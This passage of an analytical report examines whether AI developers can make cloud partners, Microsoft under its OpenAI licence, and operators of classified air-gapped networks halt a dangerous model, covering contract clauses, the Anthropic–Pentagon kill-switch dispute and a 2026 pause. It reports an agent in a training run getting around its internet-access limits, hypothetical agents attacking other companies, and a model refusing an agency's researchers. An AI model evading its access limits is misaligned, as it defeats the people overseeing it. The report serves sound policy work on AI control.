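These clauses mostly deal with customers who misbehave or attackers who threaten the service. They fit less well when customers are behaving properly and the model itself is dangerous. A lawyer could argue that a model whose agents break into other companies puts the service at risk, and would probably succeed, but a partner's legal department might not agree until the next day. A sentence allowing suspension when the developer reports a serious fault in the model would avoid that delay.

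Large customers often negotiate their own terms, so a bank that has built a product on Claude may have stronger promises. When a cloud service is interrupted, customers usually get a credit on their next bill, which costs the cloud partner little.

### Why a court may be too slow

If Anthropic demanded a stop and a partner refused, Anthropic could ask a judge to order the partner to comply. In extreme cases, American courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even before the other side has had a full hearing. Anthropic's lawyers would first have to write the application and collect sworn evidence. They would have to show that Anthropic was likely to win the case and that, without the order, it would suffer harm that money could not repair. The judge would also consider the harm to the partner and the public, including businesses that would lose the model.

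A developer can point to a clause in the agreement that clearly gives it the right to stop the model. Without such a clause, the judge has no promise to enforce, and the developer has to argue that the danger is real. It may struggle to win that argument on the first day. Its staff might have seen agents attack other machines in a test without yet knowing why, and the company might not want to describe the attack method in a document that others could obtain.

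Damages, which are payments for a broken contract, come much later, often after years. A court normally bases them on what the developer lost, but most of the harm from an attack would fall on hospitals, banks or other victims who have no contract with either company. The developer may even have earned money if the model stayed on sale for an extra day. Commercial contracts also often cap damages or exclude indirect losses.

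The prospect of damages can still influence a partner before an emergency, because its managers know that refusing may be expensive. The influence is small if the likely sum is small or uncertain.

### Why a partner may comply anyway

A partner may have reasons to stop a model that have nothing to do with its contract. Anthropic's filing allows a rough estimate of the fees partners would lose by stopping. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to its channel partners, a group that includes the three clouds, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, so they must have totaled at least that much, or about $15 million a day. If every Claude model stopped everywhere, the partners would together lose roughly that much in fees each day. Suspending one model would cost them less.

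Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth far more than the partners' fees. Hindustan Times puts the stake at roughly 9 per cent. At the valuation of about $2 trillion that Anthropic was seeking in September, it would be worth $180 billion, so a 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon $1.8 billion. The combined fees of all the partners would take about 120 days to reach that sum. If Amazon thought leaving a dangerous model running might cause a scandal, it would have a strong financial reason to switch the model off.

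Amazon's stake in Anthropic also gives it a reason to doubt Anthropic. A stop alarms investors, and a large shareholder that thinks Anthropic is overreacting may press it to wait. The stake gives Amazon a reason to support a stop only once Amazon accepts that the danger is real.

Anthropic is also a large customer of its partners. It has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports total computing commitments of $895.4 billion from an amended filing. These commitments give Anthropic limited leverage because it must pay the three clouds whether or not it uses the capacity. As a customer, it can threaten only to place future orders elsewhere. It might also want to threaten to withhold its next model, but the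 commitment to supply Bedrock that the CMA described could prevent that.

Competition between models may help the developer, because a cloud partner with good substitutes loses less by complying and has less reason to delay by arguing. When Claude stops, some of Google's customers may move to Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft can offer theirs GPT.

Employees of developers and their cloud partners often know one another. The FTC's staff found that at least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and that developers met their cloud partners regularly to solve technical problems. The CMA also found a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly about technical matters. An engineer who can call someone they know at the partner may get a model blocked faster than lawyers could by invoking the contract, but only if that person is available and has the authority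 to block it.

A written warning from the developer also weakens the partner's legal position, because a partner that kept the model running could hardly claim ignorance of the danger if someone was hurt. This may be the quickest form of pressure a developer has, since it takes only an email that describes the danger and asks the partner to stop the model.

### The notice to Cursor

A developer that ends a business relationship usually has plenty of time. In 2026 SpaceX, the parent company of Grok's developer, bought Cursor, which makes a popular program for writing code with AI models from several developers. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

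That gave Cursor 76 days to move its users to other models and gave both companies time to negotiate. OpenAI lost little by waiting, because its concern was commercial and Cursor's users were doing nothing dangerous with GPT. In an emergency, even one day's notice could leave the model available for too long to prevent the harm.

OpenAI also needed much less from other companies than a developer would need for an emergency stop. It could cut off Cursor on its own API without affecting any other customer. An emergency stop on Bedrock or Azure would affect all customers of a model, and the cloud provider would have to carry it out.

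The Cursor case does point to a gap that matters for misuse, because a company that loses access to GPT through OpenAI could try to buy it from Microsoft or Amazon. To enforce the cut-off, OpenAI would need the right to make its partners refuse a named customer too. It is unclear whether its agreements include that right. A developer that discovers an attacker on its own service needs the same right, and must be able to use it within minutes.

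### Clauses for an emergency stop

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, proposed that developers prepare for dangers that appear only after a model's release. Drawing on cybersecurity incident response, they described measures ranging from restrictions on particular users to a complete shutdown. They recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams and plans for these measures, and establish with downstream users in advance that developers may take them.

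A developer that hands its weights to Amazon for Bedrock gives up part of the control that developers are advised to keep. Its contract with the partner has to make up for this loss. The table lists the clauses that would help most, with the objections a partner would probably raise. The times are only examples.

| Subject | What the partner would agree to | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Act on the developer's signed statement that there is an emergency, and dispute it afterwards | The developer may be wrong or have a commercial motive |
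| Scope | Stop every name, region, fine-tuned version, batch job and internal use of the model | Internal products may fail without warning |
| Deadline | Confirm receipt in 10 minutes, refuse new requests in one hour and end running work in two | A rushed change could damage other services |
| Contact | Keep someone with authority on call at all hours, and rehearse twice a year | Dozens of developers may ask for the same |
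| Proof | Let the developer test from ordinary accounts, and supply logs within a day | Logs may reveal customers' data |
| Customer terms | Reserve the right to suspend without notice, and require the same of resellers | Banks and hospitals may refuse such terms |
| Remedy | Pay a fixed sum for each hour of delay | The partner would pay for faults it could not prevent |

The hardest clause to negotiate would be the trigger, which defines when the partner must stop the model. If the partner may first judge whether an emergency exists, the developer can only argue for a stop. Banks solved a similar problem with demand guarantees, in which the bank promises to pay as soon as the beneficiary presents the agreed document. The bank normally does not investigate the underlying dispute, and a customer who thinks the demand was unjustified has to pay and can sue afterward. A partner could similarly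 agree to stop the model when it receives the developer's signed statement that an emergency exists.

Partners would reasonably fear abuse, because Anthropic competes with Amazon and Google for the same customers. It could in theory declare an emergency on their clouds, keep its own service open and take the business they lost. The agreement could prevent this with a reverse parity clause, which would make a demand to stop a model valid only if the developer has also stopped it on its own service. The clause would need an exception for dangers that exist at only one partner, such as a suspected theft of weights. In those cases, an independent expert could review the evidence within a few days while the model stayed off.

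The developer could also promise to repay the partner for customer credits and legal claims arising from a stop. The partner would then have less to lose by acting first, and the promise would discourage careless demands. But a young developer might be unable to pay for the losses of thousands of businesses, so the two companies would presumably agree on a cap, and the partner would bear the risk of losses above it.

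The fixed sum for delay has to be large enough to make delay unprofitable. Suppose a partner would lose $200,000 an hour by stopping a model, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an arbitrator would later uphold the demand. The charge would have to be above $250,000 an hour, because 0.8 times $250,000 is $200,000. American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is out of proportion to any loss the parties could have expected, so the contract should explain how the parties arrived at it. A partner that is clearly trying to stop the model but has technical trouble could pay less.

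During a declared emergency, the agreement would also have to suspend the developer's promises to supply the model, give advance notice of important decisions and meet revenue targets, because these promises work against a stop. Lawyers could write this in a paragraph, but the investors who obtained the promises would want something in return.

Cloud companies might also worry about agreeing on common stop rules, because they are competitors and regulators already watch their ties with developers. The developer could reduce that concern by making a separate agreement with each company, all with the same deadlines. It could then contact all the companies at once, without them having to coordinate with each other.

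## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has stronger rights than an ordinary partner because it holds a licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032. As long as Microsoft keeps to the licence's conditions, OpenAI can't treat Microsoft's use of a model as a breach of OpenAI's rights. If OpenAI wanted a GPT model stopped on Azure and Microsoft disagreed, the outcome would depend on whether the licence lets OpenAI withdraw a single model before the licence ends.

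The summaries that OpenAI and Microsoft have published of their agreements don't mention such a right. Neither company seems to have published the full text now in force, so the right may exist in an unpublished clause.

Microsoft has had its own copies of OpenAI's models since at least 2020. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the exhibits from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. In a text message from October 2020, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Musk, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products". To show that OpenAI was still independent, Altman added that it kept the autonomy to release its work itself. But having a copy to use in its own products also makes Microsoft fairly independent of OpenAI.

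### How the terms changed from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The original agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the intellectual property (IP) behind OpenAI's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

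The definition mattered because Microsoft's rights would shrink once OpenAI reached AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that, before October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived. Microsoft then risked losing access to later models but could keep using the ones it already had. This clause was the strongest power OpenAI is known to have had over the licence, but it would not have stopped a model already running on Azure.

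The companies rewrote the agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

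The October terms also separated research IP from what is needed to run a model. Research IP included OpenAI's confidential methods and models meant only for research or internal use. It excluded model architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these.

On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that Microsoft's exclusive licence was unchanged. An amendment on 27 April made the licence non-exclusive. According to OpenAI's summary (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's IP "for models and products through 2032", and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft can't or won't support what they need.

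Foley concludes from the April terms that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on AGI either. In February, the companies had said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged, according to a statement quoted by Willison. The April summary mentions neither AGI nor the expert panel, so it is unclear whether a declaration of AGI would still affect the licence.

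### Could Microsoft keep a model running against OpenAI's wishes?

Microsoft already runs GPT on its own machines, and the October terms gave it rights to the weights and the inference code. So in practice it could keep a model running without OpenAI's help.

Microsoft may have the legal right to keep offering a model that OpenAI wants to withdraw, at least in a commercial disagreement. Suppose OpenAI wanted to retire an old model to push customers towards a more expensive one. Microsoft could reply that a licence through 2032 would be worth little if OpenAI could end it one model at a time. OpenAI would need a clause that let it withdraw individual models, and it has never announced one.

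In an emergency, OpenAI would have a better argument for making Microsoft stop selling a model. A well-drafted licence would probably require Microsoft to obey the law and might require it to follow certain safety policies. The only safety condition in the published summaries is the phrase about "appropriate safety guardrails", which is weak. It appears to apply only to models made after AGI, so it may not cover any model now on sale. The summary doesn't define "appropriate" or give either company the power to decide what it means. Microsoft might also be able to meet the condition by adding a filter or limiting who may use the model, while keeping it on sale.

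The April summary does not repeat the phrase, but an amendment normally leaves unchanged terms in place, so the condition may well still apply.

Microsoft's rights may also cover models that OpenAI decides not to release. The October terms counted models intended only for internal use as research IP, to which Microsoft had rights until 2030 or AGI. If OpenAI held back a finished model because it was dangerous, Microsoft could perhaps claim access to it as research, though not necessarily permission to sell it.

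As at Amazon, a stop would also have to reach the partner's own products. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, it offers AI features in its office software, LinkedIn and its Dynamics business software. It is unclear which of these use OpenAI's models. Microsoft is also allowed to use OpenAI's IP to build new models. The October terms allowed it to use that IP to pursue AGI, within computing limits well above what developers used for the leading models of the time. A model Microsoft built from OpenAI's technology might share a dangerous fault with the original, but a request that named only GPT would not cover that model.

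Microsoft would have a financial reason to keep selling a model that OpenAI had stopped offering on its own service, because it would profit from every customer who moved to Azure. Since April, Microsoft has not had to share its revenue from OpenAI's models with OpenAI. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue, which SiliconANGLE, citing CNBC, puts at 20 per cent. Those payments run through 2030, up to a total cap. At that rate, Microsoft gets $20 when a customer spends $100 with OpenAI directly, but if the customer spends it on Azure, Microsoft keeps the full $100, less the cost of running the model.

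Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to help stop the models if it believes the danger is real, as Amazon's stake in Anthropic does for Amazon. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, roughly 27 per cent of the company.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft did not settle what the licence allows. In May 2023, Musk wrote that Microsoft might have "de facto control over AGI". But according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), the jury found that he had waited too long to bring his claims, which were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury did not have to decide whether Microsoft could refuse a request to stop a model. The 2019 contract is also an uncertain guide to that question, because the companies have revised their agreement at least three times since the start of 2025.

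### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models for serious risks before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it used GPT-4, which was then unreleased, and that the board hadn't approved the test.

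When the *New York Times* asked about this in 2024, Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft said the board approved the test afterwards.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment in India among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

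Nobody has shown that Microsoft defied an instruction. The test was small, and a team at Bing may not have known that it needed approval. That is hardly more reassuring for a developer, because Microsoft had the weights and the servers, so nothing technical prevented it from going ahead, and a joint board can only review what someone brings to it. A stop on Azure would also depend on Microsoft's staff following the agreed procedure. It is unclear whether the joint board still exists, as it does not appear in the October 2025 or April 2026 summary.

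### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Microsoft (2023) said the same day that it had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and "full access to everything we need" for its product plans.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in an interview for On with Kara Swisher (2023) that customers would have no reason to worry if OpenAI disappeared the next day, because Microsoft had all the IP rights it needed to serve the product and continue the research by itself. He said it also had the people, the computing power and the data. He described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", since its engineers built the infrastructure and the tools and tuned the code that runs on the chips.

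These remarks are the clearest public evidence that Microsoft thought it could run GPT without OpenAI. But Nadella was trying to calm customers and investors, and had good reason to make Microsoft's position sound strong. He was also talking about OpenAI collapsing. A right to keep serving customers after a supplier fails is common in technology contracts, and it can coexist with a duty to stop when a healthy supplier reports a danger. The terms have changed since then, but Microsoft still seems confident. After the April amendment, Nadella told investors that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's frontier models through 2032 and planned to "fully exploit it", according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*.

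Microsoft also had leverage beyond the licence. It offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, and other researchers seemed likely to follow them. Semafor judged at the time that this blocked almost any move OpenAI could make. By 21 November OpenAI was changing its board and bringing Altman back. If the board had ordered a model stopped that week, it would have had to enforce the order against Microsoft, which held the weights and was about to hire OpenAI's staff.

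It would also have been unclear who could give the order. On 17 November Microsoft said it was committed to "Mira and the team", meaning Mira Murati, the interim chief executive. Two days later Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, said he looked forward to working with her successor, Emmett Shear. On 21 November he welcomed the new board and said he had agreed with Altman and Brockman that both had a key role to play. If one of these leaders had asked Microsoft to stop GPT-4 and another had cancelled the request, Microsoft could reasonably have waited to see who won. An agreed list of people who may request a stop helps only if the contract also covers disputes over who leads the developer.

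### China in 2024

In June 2024 OpenAI warned users in China that it would block them from its API. It had never officially supported the country, but many programmers there had found ways to connect. The block took effect on 9 July. Microsoft said that nothing had changed on Azure, where eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models on servers outside the country.

OpenAI was therefore refusing a group of customers whom Microsoft continued to serve with the same models. A business in Shanghai that lost access to OpenAI's API in July could have applied to Microsoft. OpenAI was only deciding who could use its own service, not trying to stop a model. There is no public sign that it asked Microsoft to do the same, and it may have been content with the arrangement, since Microsoft checked its business customers. The case shows that a restriction OpenAI announces for its own API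 does not extend to Azure unless Microsoft adopts it.

### Who at OpenAI can order a halt

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit foundation can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out this power. OpenAI agreed to the memorandum in order to restructure, and signed it the day before its new deal with Microsoft.

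The memorandum protects the committee from commercial pressure. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the board of the business, though he can attend that board's meetings and receives its information. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders such as Microsoft. The foundation must notify the Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority.

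The memorandum applies only to its parties, the Attorney General and OpenAI with its subsidiaries, and the committee oversees the foundation and its "controlled affiliates". Microsoft is a minority shareholder and Amazon a business partner, so neither company is bound by the memorandum or overseen by the committee. The committee could forbid OpenAI to deliver a new model to them. If they already have a model, the committee could at most make OpenAI ask them to stop, and OpenAI's power to insist would depend on its contracts.

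It isn't even certain that the committee can order a withdrawal. "Halting the release" most naturally means preventing a launch. The broader power to require "mitigation measures" probably covers taking a model off sale, but the memorandum doesn't mention that case. In 2015, Altman proposed a similar safety board to Musk as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Such a check works well while the developer has the only copy of the weights, but once a partner has its own copy, it can run the model without the approval of either the developer or the board.

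A halt could also breach OpenAI's promise to ship products first on Azure, for example if the committee allowed a model on OpenAI's own closely monitored service but not on anyone else's. The published terms contain no exception for safety. The only exception is for capabilities that Microsoft can't or won't support, and OpenAI might try to argue that adequate monitoring is such a capability.

### The pause of September 2026

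In late September 2026, OpenAI announced a pause for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The pause covered training, testing and any inference in which the models used tools. Taken literally, that could include customers' agents on Azure and Bedrock. GPT-6 Astra had become available on Foundry three weeks earlier.

The pause probably did not reach the partners, though this is not publicly known. If it had, companies' agents would have stopped working, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon seems to have announced such an interruption. OpenAI's announcement also dealt mainly with its own research and listed inference alongside training and testing. Most likely, OpenAI stopped its own staff and systems from running the models with tools, while customers kept using the versions already on sale. If so, the pause did not test OpenAI's power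 over its partners.

Stopping only tool use on a partner's cloud would have been technically awkward. When a customer's agent uses a tool, the model only writes a request, for instance to run a certain command, and the customer's software carries it out. The partner could reject every call to the model that includes a list of tools, but customers could get round this by describing the tools in ordinary text and having their software look for commands in the answers. To be sure of ending tool use, the partner would have to suspend the whole model, including for customers who only wanted a document summarised.

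### Amazon's terms

Amazon runs GPT on its own servers, as Microsoft does, but Amazon's legal position seems weaker. In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced that AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of agents. Amazon's customers would also get a Stateful Runtime Environment, which helps them manage the data their agents use. Until the April amendment, Microsoft was the only cloud company that could offer OpenAI's API. Foley notes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

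| Term | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for offering the models | Licence to models and products through 2032 | Distribution deal; no comparable licence announced |
| Rights to weights and inference code | Yes, under the October 2025 terms | Not public |
| Special position | OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, with an exception | Only outside cloud to distribute Frontier |
| Investment in OpenAI | About 27 per cent in October 2025 | $50 billion planned |
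| Published safety condition | "Appropriate safety guardrails" for models made after AGI | None |
| Published right of recall | None | None |

If Amazon has only a distribution agreement, its right to run GPT presumably ends when the agreement does. OpenAI could threaten to end the agreement, which would leave Amazon needing a new legal basis for every copy it kept. The same threat would be much weaker against Microsoft before 2032. This difference would matter more in a dispute lasting months than in the first hours of an emergency, when OpenAI would probably have to wait for staff at either company to act.

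Amazon's exclusive role with Frontier could also complicate a stop, because a runtime that stores an agent's data may still hold it after the model is shut off. The agent could then resume where it left off when service returns. If the agent had been doing something harmful, OpenAI would want Amazon to freeze that data as well as the model.

OpenAI negotiated with Amazon seven years after its first contract with Microsoft. By then it had far more experience of what its models could do, and more than one cloud company wanted to sell them, so it was in a much better position to insist on a right to recall them. SiliconANGLE points out that because Microsoft's licence is non-exclusive, OpenAI can share its technology with other companies. Each new licence could give another company a long-term right to run the models, unless OpenAI reserves the power to withdraw them.

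## Copies in classified and disconnected systems

Some customers, including intelligence agencies and armed forces, protect secret material by running closed models on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. Staff carry software and data in on physical media or send them through a tightly controlled transfer point. A developer can supply a copy of its model to such a network but can't send that copy commands afterwards, so it has to ask the people who run the network to stop the model.

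Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic answered that it had no way to do so. Both made these claims in litigation, where Anthropic had a strong interest in stressing how little control it had. If its account is right, Anthropic also can't stop the military's copies of Claude in an emergency.

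### What the air gap changes

Anthropic can't log in to Amazon's copies of Claude on Bedrock either, but it can open an ordinary Bedrock account to test whether a model still responds, and it would soon hear from customers if one did. On a classified network it has no such account, and users may not be allowed to talk about their work.

| What the developer wants to do | Claude on Bedrock | A copy on a disconnected network |
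|---|---|---|
| Ask for a stop | Contact AWS | Contact the operator, who passes the request to staff inside |
| Notice a problem | Figures or warnings from AWS, and public complaints | Only what the operator reports |
| Check that the model has stopped | Send test requests from many regions | Take the operator's word, or send someone with a security clearance |
| Confirm deletion | Take AWS's word | Take the operator's word |
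| Supply a corrected model | Deliver it to AWS | Deliver it for approval and transfer into the network |

The last column is mostly inference, because the rules differ between networks and are often secret themselves.

A classified network can be as large as a commercial cloud region, so its operator can probably block a model for all users from one place. But governments keep separate networks for different levels of secrecy, and staff may have to repeat the block on each one. A developer trying to stop every copy would therefore have to count each network as an additional partner.

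### The route through Amazon and Palantir

In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud, in an environment approved for data up to the "Secret" level. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks.

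Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through such partner platforms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how a model is deployed. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a main defence contractor. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test it, partly with prompts that resemble real tasks, before the Pentagon approves it for use. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

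Claude Gov includes a program that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the program can't block anything. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon is a contract that the company has no technical means of enforcing.

The developer would therefore have to ask Amazon, the contractor that runs the platform or the Pentagon to stop the model. Amazon could presumably block the model in its cloud, and Palantir could remove it from its software, but it is unclear whether either could do so without the military's consent. Both companies also have large government contracts to protect, so they would have good reason to ask the Pentagon first.

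### The claims about a kill switch

The dispute began because Anthropic's usage policy did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Amodei refused on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. That label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might sabotage its systems.

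Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made the technical argument for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", the possibility that the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic's main technical witness was Thiyagu Ramasamy. According to the summary site AIChief, he spent six years at AWS overseeing AI for government clients, some of it in classified environments, then set up the Anthropic team that brings Claude to national security customers. In his March declaration, quoted by AI News (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had no back door or remote "kill switch" and that its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable the models. They also could not see what military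 users typed. Anthropic could supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider approved.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court in Washington on 22 April, added that a deployed model is "static". Using the model doesn't change its weights, so it can't drift by itself. To repair a fault, Anthropic has to supply a new model rather than a small patch, and the new model goes through testing and approval again. Anthropic says it can influence how Claude behaves on these systems only before the Pentagon puts a model into use.

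Michael answered in a further declaration, which listed ways Anthropic could affect a model before and after delivery. One of his points apparently concerned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that these engineers could reach a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision. With that permission, they could help shut down the model in an emergency and watch staff delete the files.

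### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then, the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

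This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic has no remote control over these copies, because the government had strong reasons to dispute the point and could examine its own systems. However, the court relied on written statements and did not inspect any servers.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority relied on Anthropic's own admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and the contract permitted. They did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that this law does not require a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent,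 according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

According to the law firm Steptoe, two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The California court had given less weight to what seem to be the same two incidents. In its account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The other incident was a comment by an Anthropic executive to a military software supplier. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

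The litigation continues. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

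The two rulings are compatible on the question of remote control. The majority in Washington worried about behaviour that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which stays in the weights wherever they are copied. Such training can't replace an emergency stop, because the developer has to choose the forbidden tasks before it knows what will go wrong. The developer could perhaps train a model to refuse all work after a certain date, but the model gets the date from the operator's software, which could supply a false one. Trying this would also give the Pentagon a much better argument for excluding the developer than Anthropic's existing restrictions did.

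### How long the phase-out took

Civilian agencies cut off Claude quickly. Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February. The same day, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, announced it was suspending all Anthropic models on its shared AI service, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. By the end of that week, Claude was no longer available on the Treasury's systems.

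Trump gave the Pentagon much longer, six months, and an internal memo in early March set a 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and networks. The deadline also applied to defence contractors and fell at the start of September.

The civilian agencies had an easier task than the Pentagon. Most only had to block their own users' access, for example with a firewall rule, which amounts to a suspension for one customer. The Pentagon wanted to remove Claude from its systems entirely, but it had built Claude into work such as intelligence analysis, and a replacement model needed its own testing and approval. AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that OpenAI agreed to supply the military after the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract.

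Contractors also had to work out which of their uses the order covered. Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the order applied only where a customer used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. A company that used Claude for both military and civilian customers would have had to separate the two uses.

The removal apparently took longer than planned. On 26 September, more than three weeks after the deadline, ETV Bharat wrote that the appeals ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude. In October, Steptoe expected the Pentagon to repeat its instructions to contractors to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems. It is unclear whether all the copies have been deleted.

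The lawsuits may have caused some of the delay. The California court blocked one designation in March, and the administration then withdrew it, but the Washington court left the other in force. Axios' *Anthropic* reported in April that the company could not take part in new Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. The government was also adding Anthropic's newer technology while it removed the old. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April.

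The 180 days are a poor estimate of how long an emergency stop would take. Staff can block a model or delete a file within minutes of getting an order, and most of the 180 days were probably for finding and replacing every use of Claude. An operator who thought the model was dangerous could block it first and accept the disruption. But the Pentagon chose to keep using Claude for months even after calling it a national security risk. It is unlikely to move faster when the developer asks it to give up a model it trusts.

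The government could also have tried to make Anthropic continue. Three days before the order, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. The act lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, though Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

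### Gemini and GPT on disconnected networks

Customers can run Gemini, like Claude, without an internet connection. In August 2025, Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, a set of machines and software that customers can install in their own data centres. Google designed this version to work without any connection to Google. Gemini has far fewer outside sellers than Claude, but Google can't reach the copies in these installations over a network.

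In May 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into an isolated cloud for top-secret American government work. Microsoft described the model as static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them. To stop a model there, OpenAI would have to persuade both Microsoft, which has its own licence, and the government customer.

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon may give it some influence over how the military's copies behave. The two allegedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei, whose company had lost the business OpenAI had just won, dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. It is unclear whether the layer would let OpenAI stop a model or only filter some requests.

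It is also unclear whether Gemini or GPT needs a periodic licence check to keep running on these networks. If it does, staff would have to bring in each renewal by hand, because the software could not contact the developer over the internet. The developer could stop a copy by withholding the next renewal, but the model would keep running until the current licence expired. This method would be most secure if the renewal contained an encryption key.

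### Why the buyer wants no outside switch

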